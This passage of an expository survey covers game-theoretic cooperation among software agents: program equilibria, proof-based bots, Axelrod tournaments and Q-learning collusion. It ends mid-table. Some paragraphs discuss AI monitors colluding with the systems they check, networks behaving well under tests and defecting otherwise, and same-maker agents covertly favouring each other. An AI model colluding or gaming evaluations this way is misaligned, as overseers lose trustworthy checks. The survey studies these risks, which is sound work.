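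Agents may not find or keep such an equilibrium. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proved that essentially none of the belief-free equilibria is evolutionarily stable. These equilibria depend on players being equally well off with several strategies, so a player has no incentive to stay with the one the equilibrium needs. A learning algorithm that adjusts towards higher scores could drift away from that strategy without its score falling.

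Patience and good information can partly substitute for each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, given how much they value the future, how precise the signals are and how much payoffs vary during play. A high δ alone therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, since noisier signals require a higher δ. The limit becomes severe in large groups. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that if signals reveal almost nothing about any single player's move, every equilibrium stays close to single-round play in every period, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defection.

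Communication offers a simpler remedy for small groups. If the assistants publicly report what they observed after each phase, they again have a shared record on which to base punishments, provided that neither gains by reporting falsely. Several of the folk theorems that Sugaya reviews rely on such reports. This remedy isn't open to everyone, since antitrust law forbids competing sellers to communicate in order to keep prices high.

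## Mathematical results on programs that read each other's code

In a repeated game, an agent has to infer the other agent's rule from its moves, and it can punish a defection only in a later round. Software agents may be able to read each other's code before they move. If they can, mutual cooperation becomes possible in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

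Suppose the two travel companies each submit a program to play one round for them. Each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects. The companies are playing a larger game, in which each chooses a program instead of a move. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called a Nash equilibrium of the larger game a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both companies submit it, both get 3. If one company switches to any other program, it gets at most 1, because the texts no longer match and the other company's program defects. The two copies are therefore a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Tennenholtz used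 programs of this type to prove a folk theorem for a single round. Such programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided that each player gets at least what it can secure alone.

The equilibrium breaks if the two programs' texts differ at all. If one company's programmer renames a variable, both programs still follow the same rule, but neither recognises the other, so they defect and get 1 each. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot and note that a designer could give it a list of acceptable programs. Someone would then have to settle the list in advance and change it whenever a listed program was updated.

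### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with limited computing time. This version searches every text of up to k characters for a valid proof that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

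DUPOC is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is hard to see because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Such a proof seems to need another proof inside it, and so on without end, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% predicted that both would defect.

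The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove the sentence "if statement p has a proof, then p is true", then it can also prove p itself. We expect any statement with a proof to be true, but a consistent system can't prove this about its own proofs for every statement. If it could, Löb's theorem would let it prove every statement, including false ones.

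Call the two programs A and B. Let a be the statement "A cooperates with B" and b the statement "B cooperates with A".

1. By A's code, a is true if b has a short enough proof. By B's code, b is true if a has one.
2. Suppose "a and b" has a proof. Then a and b each have a proof, so by step 1 both are true.
3. The proof system can follow steps 1 and 2, because they use only the two programs' code. It can therefore prove that if "a and b" has a proof, then "a and b" is true.
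4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "a and b".
5. Both programs find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then the programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can then also prove that it has one, and by combining the two it can prove that the programs cooperate, which makes them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is what the sentence states. This argument is therefore a proof of the sentence, so the programs cooperate.

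A pair of DUPOCs is also a program equilibrium. No program can get 5 against DUPOC, so none can get more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Unlike two CliqueBots, two DUPOCs can cooperate even if they differ in text or programming language.

### Pairings that defy intuition

Critch and colleagues also describe a mirror image of DUPOC called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD defects only after proving that the other program defects, so it never exploits anyone. Two CUPODs still defect against each other, which follows from the same five steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates". The table lists the row program's move first, and its results hold when k is large enough.

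| | DUPOC | CUPOD | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| **CUPOD** | C, D | D, D | C, C | D, D |

Critch and colleagues guessed the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled it for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their system, swapping C and D throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two must make opposite moves. Because DUPOC is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects, while CUPOD cooperates.

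Even specialists can misjudge these games. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They answered that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program when k is large. If the program defects, then "if I cooperate, the other defects" is automatically true because its first half is false. A proof that the program defects is therefore enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

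DUPOC also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DUPOC but defects against unconditional cooperators.

Some randomness does little harm to cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with at least that probability. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 98% at q = 0.99. An accidental defection starts a cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, but not between these programs, because they respond to code and ignore past moves.

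### Running the other program

A program could instead run the other one, with its own code as the input, and copy the result. If both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each run starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise run the other program and copy its result. At ε = 0.1, the chain of simulations averages nine runs. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each earlier program copies that cooperation.

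Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. A chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − ε, which corresponds to δ in a repeated game. Tit-for-tat needs δ ≥ 2/3 at the standard payoffs, so ε can be at most 1/3.

If the only concern were programs that always defect, the limit on ε would be higher, at 1/2. Such a program gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages less than 3 whenever ε is below 1/2. But a program that defects only occasionally can do better, because its opponent copies a separate run from the one that counts. The program can cooperate in the copied run and defect in the real one. At ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02 on average. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where defection is less tempting, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program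 Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3.

The same note shows that simulation-based and proof-based programs can cooperate with each other. If DUPOC cooperates, the simulating program does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make DUPOC cooperate, which would in turn make the simulating program cooperate. As before, Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with them after a small change that allows for the simulating program's occasional unconditional cooperation. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

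Simulation becomes harder with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, and each of those runs does the same, so the number of runs grows without limit when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. With that shared list, they recover almost all of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They also prove that simulation-based programs without shared randomness can't achieve every outcome the theorem covers.

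### Which programs spread

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof failed. Duclaux and colleagues assume that such a proof doesn't fit within the limit k, then repeat the analysis under the opposite assumption.

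Their main analysis uses eight of the programs: always cooperate, always defect, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate the opponent against simple test programs. One of the four, TitForTatBot, copies what the opponent does to a program that always cooperates. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. With players free to choose programs at random, the game has 21 extreme equilibria, from which all the others can be built as mixtures. They form three groups:

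| Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. No other program is in all of them.

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC survived alongside always cooperate and TitForTatBot. These three programs always cooperate with one another, so they earn the same. Random drift, which the model leaves out, could therefore push DUPOC below the share needed to sustain cooperation.

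The share of populations reaching full cooperation depends somewhat on the set of programs and on the assumption made about the open question. It fell to 97.5% when Duclaux and colleagues added two hostile programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC. It was 95.9% with the original eight programs and the opposite assumption.

### Programs with partial information

Full access to another agent's code is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that are given only a probability for each of the eight programs they might face. Programs that resemble the real opponent, either in behaviour or in code, are assigned higher probabilities. A program cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, so a higher α means more caution. Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities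 remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Cooperation appeared suddenly. With behavioural information and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more information:

| Caution α | Lowest t for full cooperation, behavioural information | Lowest t for full cooperation, information about code |
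|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of t where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time. Under the opposite assumption about the open question, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

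Every program already knows that its opponent is one of eight, and identifying one of eight takes only three bits of information, so a t of 0.48 is about 1.4 bits. An agent that meets strangers online has no such list, so the low thresholds are a poor guide to how much it would need to know. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold for such agents. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Cooperation between those systems would be collusion, so the effect is a reason to limit what they can learn about each other.

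### What the results assume

Proof-based programs need the other agent's rule in a form they can analyse. A neural network has no such rule written down, only weights, a long list of numbers that determine its behaviour. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible. Simulation avoids this problem because a program can run a network without analysing it. But the program needs the weights and everything else that affects the network's answer, such as its instructions, and few companies would give these to a competitor.

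An agent built on a neural network could instead submit ordinary code, which language models can now write and read for such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Such predictions are useful, but they can't replace the proof that DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation requires.

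In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a related game in which players submit strategies in ordinary language instead of code, and a language model determines what each strategy implies for a given opponent. Rewording a strategy does not ruin cooperation the way it would between CliqueBots, but the model can misinterpret the strategy.

Even for readable code, proof search may take too long. Trying candidate proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the searches would find because running them is impractical. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works best for programs that follow a common standard, which brings back some of CliqueBot's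 inflexibility. Nobody has such a proof for a neural network.

The limit on proof length can also change the outcome. PrudentBot's second proof must show that a search fails, and Barasz and colleagues use a stronger proof system for it. When Duclaux and colleagues gave PrudentBot a single limit k for both proofs, it defected against a copy of itself under their main assumption and cooperated under the opposite one.

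All of these results also assume that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, equilibria without randomisation can produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Publishing a network's weights therefore achieves little unless the other side can confirm that those weights are in use. Testing the network on sample inputs has a similar weakness, because a network that can distinguish tests from real interactions can cooperate during tests and defect otherwise.

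Finally, the players have to arrive at the same equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much of each other's code the programs can read. Glass points out that if two players both follow the rule "share with anyone who would share with me", they could consistently both share or both refuse. Two DUPOC players cooperate in this situation, while two CUPOD players defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt DUPOC-like policies before revealing their inner workings.

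A network that learns its behaviour may never reach the cooperative equilibrium. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace each program with a number that the player adjusts to raise its own payoff. Each player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, with weight γ, on the other's. When γ is high enough, a player that raises its number also makes its opponent noticeably more cooperative, so self-interested learning moves towards cooperation. Starting from even odds of cooperating, this happens when γ is above

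(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S), which is 3/7 at the standard payoffs.

Todorov and colleagues then let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to the other player. Networks that started well above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response did not reliably do so, even though both groups had full access to the other player's number.

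## Computer tournaments between hand-written strategies

The mathematical results mostly concern two agents whose rules are known, but a designer usually has to choose a rule without knowing which agents it will face. A tournament tests a rule against many opponents written by other people. Every program plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other, and the one with the highest average score wins.

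### Axelrod's two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament, for which Axelrod recruited mainly experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds, with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, which tit-for-tat won again. The 62 entrants knew the results of the first tournament and could design their programs accordingly. This time Axelrod did not tell them how long a match would last, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round. The rules gave each move a 0.346% chance of ending the match, for a median length of 200 rounds. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds,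 and used them for every pair.

Tit-for-tat won without outscoring its opponent in any match. Because it defects only in the round after the other player defects, it finishes every match either level or 5 points behind. It won because both sides scored well in most of its matches, while more aggressive programs beat some opponents and got stuck in mutual defection with others.

Axelrod advised designers to write programs that never defect first, retaliate when the other player defects, forgive once it cooperates again, and are clear enough for the other player to work out their rule. Never defecting first had the most support. Axelrod's *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000) calls this property "niceness" and describes it as the best single predictor of a program's score. The case for forgiveness rests partly on the results of grim, which is nice but never forgives. Grim came 7th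 of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was the worst of the 39 nice programs. Some opponents defected once to test the other player's response. Grim then defected for the rest of the match, and most of these opponents eventually stopped cooperating too.

Section two showed that grim sustains cooperation at a lower δ than tit-for-tat does. That result assumes that the opponent knows it is facing grim. In the tournament, a program could find this out only by defecting, after which grim defected for the rest of the match.

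### How the field decides the winner

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving Fortran code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner of the original tournament, but a different program could have won with other random numbers.

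The rerun also revealed a bug. Danny Champion's program, which came second in 1980, counts how often its opponent has cooperated, but the code did not reset the count between matches. With the bug fixed, the program came 12th. Nobody knows whether the bug affected the original result.

The field suited tit-for-tat. About 75% of all moves in the rerun were cooperative, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to get along with it. A much smaller field is enough to see why this matters. Suppose always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect play 200-round matches against each other and against copies of themselves:

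| Field | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1,200 | 1,399 | 1,404 |
| One of each, plus a second tit-for-tat | 1,800 | 1,999 | 1,608 |

In the first field, always defect wins because it scores 1,000 points against always cooperate. Adding a second copy of tit-for-tat reverses the result without changing any of the three rules, because the first copy gains 600 points from playing it, while always defect gains only 204.

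Researchers can now run this kind of check on a large scale with Axelrod-Python, a free software library that contains more than 200 published and contributed strategies. Knight and colleagues reran the original tournament with every possible combination of one to four newcomers, drawn from 209 strategies that had not been in it. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. Four newcomers among more than 60 programs can't change the field much, so these results mostly reflect how well the original entries suited tit-for-tat.

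When Knight and colleagues added a larger set of strategies, from a 2012 tournament that included several zero-determinant strategies, a generous zero-determinant strategy won. Borufsen's program came second, generous tit-for-tat third and tit-for-tat fourth. When they entered all 272 strategies at once, Borufsen's program placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. Most of the programs that ranked higher had learned their rules by playing against strategies from the library.

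In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed data from Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design of the tournament, the measure of success and the payoffs. For instance, tit-for-tat could not have won if the prize had gone to the program that outscored the most opponents.

### Tournaments with errors

Axelrod's tournaments had no errors. Since one error is enough to set two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn, critics expected the rule to do worse in tournaments that had them. How much worse depended on the error rate and on the field. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, collect several results:

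| Tournament | Error rate | Tit-for-tat's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of Axelrod's first tournament | 1% | 1st |
| Rerun based on Axelrod's second tournament | 10% | 6th of 21 |
| 2005 competition, noisy category | 10% | 33rd of 165 |

When Knight and colleagues reran the whole second tournament with an error rate of just 1%, tit-for-tat lost its lead and the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program dropped to 10th but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say the test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

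Bendor, Kramer and Stout ran a tournament to find rules that cope with errors (*When in Doubt*, 1991). It had 13 strategies, according to a list of past tournaments in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). The successful rules were generally generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly.

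Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies for noise: generosity, contrition, and win-stay, lose-shift. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to errors. When the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving itself open to exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

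A match between contrite tit-for-tat and the plain version suggests that contrition's success depends on the other player's strategy. If the contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. But if the plain player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the plain player copies the retaliation, and the two take turns defecting. Contrition repairs only a player's own mistakes, so both players need it. A generous player can end the cycle alone, whoever started it.

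Generosity has its own weakness, which appears in a small field tested by Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. They played 18 strategies against each other, first without errors and then with 10% of moves flipped. These are the ranks and average payoffs per round for seven of them:

| Strategy | No errors | 10% errors |
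|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 2nd (2.860) | 1st (2.410) |
| Grim | 3rd (2.773) | 3rd (2.297) |
| Tit-for-tat | 4th (2.647) | 6th (2.245) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 6th (2.591) | 9th (2.198) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9th (2.390) | 14th (2.140) |
| Always cooperate | 10th (2.332) | 18th (2.043) |
| Always defect | 15th (2.175) | 5th (2.278) |

(Gradual answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on.)

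Here generous tit-for-tat did worse than plain tit-for-tat, and errors raised the always-defect strategy by ten places. A likely reason is that six of the 18 strategies ignore their opponent's moves. Some repeat a fixed pattern and one moves at random. Forgiving such a program cannot make it more cooperative, and the forgiving strategy loses 1 or 2 points each time. Generosity raises a strategy's score when enough of the other agents respond to it, as they evidently did in Bendor and colleagues' tournament.

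### Telling an accident from a change of strategy

A generous rule forgives some defections without asking whether they were accidents. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau wrote a program, the Derived Belief Strategy or DBS, that tries to tell the difference. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes how it works:

1. DBS records how the other program responds to each outcome of the previous round. If the response is always the same, DBS treats it as a fixed habit.
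2. If a move breaks a habit, DBS keeps its model of the other program for the time being and watches the next few rounds.
3. If the habit returns, DBS treats the odd move as an error. If the departures persist, DBS drops the habit and learns a new model.
4. Throughout, DBS searches through possible sequences of future moves and picks the one that should score best against its current model.

Suppose DBS has found that the other program always cooperates after DBS cooperates, and that it drops a habit after three departures in a row. (This is simpler than the real program, which tracks several habits at once.) In round 21, the other program defects:

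| | Round 20 | Round 21 | Round 22 | Round 23 | Round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident:** other program | C | D | C | C | C |
| DBS | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Real change:** other program | C | D | D | D | D |
| DBS | C | C | C | C | D |

If the other program plays tit-for-tat and the defection was an accident, DBS earns 27 points over rounds 21 to 30 and the other program earns 32. Two tit-for-tat players would have taken turns defecting and earned 25 each. If the other program has switched to permanent defection, DBS earns nothing in rounds 21 to 23, while tit-for-tat would have earned 2 points. So waiting loses 2 points once, while an unnecessary feud loses half a point per round until it ends.

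DBS's tolerance of isolated departures also helps when its own move goes wrong. A tit-for-tat opponent retaliates once, DBS treats the retaliation as another such departure, and both return to cooperation.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in the noisy category of the 2005 competition, which had 165 programs and a 10% error rate. Seven of the nine finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The method worked because most entries behaved regularly enough for DBS to learn their patterns, which supports Axelrod's advice to be clear. A program is harder for DBS to learn if it often randomises or uses a longer memory than DBS models. Tit-for-two-tats follows an exact rule, but in one of Au and Nau's examples, a model that looks back only one round records it as cooperating after about two thirds of defections.

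### A team that played for one winner

The two programs that beat DBS in 2005 had help from other entries. A team from the University of Southampton had introduced the winning method a year earlier, at a competition marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. The organisers allowed several entries per person, and Southampton submitted four teams of 28 programs, which made up 112 of the 223 entries.

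According to Rogers and colleagues, who wrote the programs, each one opened with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2018 paper, gives the length of this sequence as five to ten moves. If the opponent's opening matched the team's code, the two programs treated each other as teammates. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and always defected against outsiders. When an ordinary member met the team's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, so the leader collected 5 points a round. The leader that won played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

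Southampton's programs took the top three places in the category without errors. Slany and Kienreich report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the winner scored 117,057 and the best program outside the team scored 100,611. That program was grim, which had come 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered teams of their own, attribute grim's success to its opponents. About half of them defected against every program they did not recognize, and grim cooperated with them for only one round before defecting back.

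Errors helped the team. Its programs could still recognise each other because they used error-correcting codes, which add redundant moves so that a sequence remains recognisable when some of its moves flip. In Rogers and colleagues' tests against 18 ordinary strategies, a leader with one helper never won without errors but won 48% of tournaments at a 10% error rate. With four helpers, it won 90% without errors and 96% at the 10% rate. Errors damaged cooperation among the other strategies, while teammates that had recognised each other could ignore the occasional wrong move. Outsiders did worse when a team was present. At the 10% error rate, tit-for-tat's average payoff fell from 2.245 with no team in the field to 2.103 with a team of five.

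The Southampton programs recognised each other from their moves alone, whereas CliqueBot, from the previous section, reads its copies' code. Agents from one maker could therefore favour each other even if outsiders cannot read their code and the agents cannot exchange messages. The advantage also grows with the number of copies, and a widely used AI agent could have far more than 28 copies.

The competition rewarded sacrifice more than most markets would, because only the leader's score counted. In 2005 Southampton's leader averaged 433.8 points, against 408.0 for the best version of DBS. But the leader and its 19 helpers together averaged 379.9, less than any version of DBS scored. A company that cares about the total earnings of its agents has less reason to sacrifice 19 of them for one. It could still gain by having them cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else.

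Limiting each entrant to one program doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Slany and Kienreich entered some of their 2004 programs under an invented name, apparently without the organisers noticing. They also describe how easily innocent entrants can be suspected. In a 2005 category that allowed one entry each, two weak programs gave away points to the winner in a way that looked arranged. After a closer look, they decided it was most likely a coincidence, because the winner's ordinary attempts to repair cooperation had happened to trigger the weak programs' exploitable behaviour. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every set of programs, whether the programs are colluding.

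### Axelrod's advice in 45,600 tournaments

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the broadest test of Axelrod's advice in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew about 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. Each field played four tournaments: one with a fixed match length, one with errors, one in which each match could end after any round, and one with both errors and random endings. The main analysis includes only tournaments with error rates and ending probabilities of at most 10%.

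In the simplest tournaments, which had a fixed length and no errors, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to finish nearer the top (correlation 0.50). The correlation fell to 0.21 with errors and disappeared with both errors and random endings. Retaliation was linked to success more consistently, as strategies that tended to cooperate after mutual defection finished lower in all four types of tournament.

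The evidence on forgiveness is mixed. Strategies that cooperated more often after an opponent exploited them tended to finish lower in every type of tournament. Yet the winners of tournaments with errors often forgave about half of such defections. Both findings can be true if many strategies in the library forgive too much. In short matches, many winners did not forgive at all.

Axelrod's warnings against being clever or envious held up less well. Complicated programs often won, although ten of the top 15 in the simplest setting had trained against strategies from the same library, which gave them an advantage. DBS had no such training, and its median rank in tournaments with errors was first. Many winners also scored somewhat more than their opponents. Earlier work on the trained programs found that they exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. Zero-determinant strategies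 that try to extort from everyone rarely reached the top, because they can't switch back to cooperation when an opponent resists.

Glynatsi and colleagues add their own recommendation to adapt to the other strategies in the tournament. In most types of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average player. This may help explain tit-for-tat's early success, since copying each opponent's last move automatically brings a program close to that average. The recommendation is harder to use as a design rule, because a designer rarely knows the average in advance.

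No strategy did well in all four types of tournament. A ranking is informative only if the test field resembles the agents the rule will face. Even a random draw from the library reflects what researchers have chosen to publish over four decades, which may not resemble the agents a travel assistant will meet. A developer can still use the library to find weaknesses in a rule.

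## Simulations of programs that learn their strategy

Some of the highest-ranked programs in the Axelrod-Python library learned their rules by playing against the library's other strategies, which did not change. If two companies' agents both learn, each agent's opponent keeps changing during training, and neither company knows in advance what rule its agent will learn. Most simulations of this situation use a method called Q-learning.

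### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish and a column for each move. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the program's total payoff if it makes move a in situation s and then keeps choosing the moves with the highest estimates, with each later round weighted by δ as before. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one. After each round, it updates the entry for the move it made:

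new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one round can shift the estimate. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.9 and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 20, the highest in its row. If both programs cooperate again, the new estimate is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.9 × 20) = 20.15. If both kept cooperating, the estimate would slowly rise toward 30.

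### Learning without a record of past moves

If neither program observes anything about earlier rounds, each has a table with one row and two entries. Neither can retaliate against defection, so defecting earns more whatever the other program does, as in a single round. The two programs drift to mutual defection if their estimates are accurate.

The estimates can stay inaccurate for a long time, as Banchio and Mantegazza showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each have two dollars and can keep them or put them into a pool, which grows by a factor m and is then split equally. When m was large, simulated programs without memory cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles:

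1. While both cooperate, occasional random defections pay well, so the estimate for defecting rises.
2. One program switches to defecting. Cooperating now pays the other badly, and it soon switches too.
3. Mutual defection pays little, so both programs' estimates for defecting fall.
4. Neither program tries cooperation often enough to correct its estimate, which still mostly reflects the earlier period of mutual cooperation. Both go back to cooperating.

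If the programs start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation predicts that they always end up defecting if they pick moves at random in at least 1 − √((2 − m)/m) of rounds. At m = 1.8 that is two thirds of rounds, whereas most studies use 10% or less. The cycles also stop if a program updates both of its estimates after every round by working out what the other move would have earned. So these programs cooperate because they have learned too little, and they have no way to punish a defection.

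### Learning with a record of the last round

A program that observes the last round has a table with four rows, one for each possible outcome of that round. Choosing the best move in each row gives it a memory-one strategy. Defecting can now hurt it in later rounds because the other program can respond.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that learning can then lead from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. Both players in their model use the same table. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6, it works like this:

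1. Both players defect, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.
2. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started above 2.5, it eventually becomes the higher one, and both players cooperate.
3. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards (1 + 0.6 × 3)/(1 − 0.6²) ≈ 4.4.
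4. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 4.4, the players now cooperate there as well. They still defect when their last moves differed, which makes the rule win-stay, lose-shift.

The program learns this conditional rule without being given it, but only if its starting estimates are optimistic but not too optimistic. The proof also requires δ to be above the threshold at which win-stay, lose-shift is stable, which rules out the standard payoffs. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to programs that occasionally explore, and found similar behaviour in simulations that replaced the table with neural networks.

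### Comparison with people

In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues compared Q-learning programs with people in the same repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and combined three values of R with four of δ. For the programs, they also varied the memory, the learning rate and the amount of exploration, and simulated 1,000 pairs for each of the 900 combinations. They ran new experiments with 240 human participants for some of the games and used earlier data for the others.

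The table gives the share of cooperative moves, first for programs and then for people. These programs remembered one round and used the learning and exploration settings common in earlier work.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
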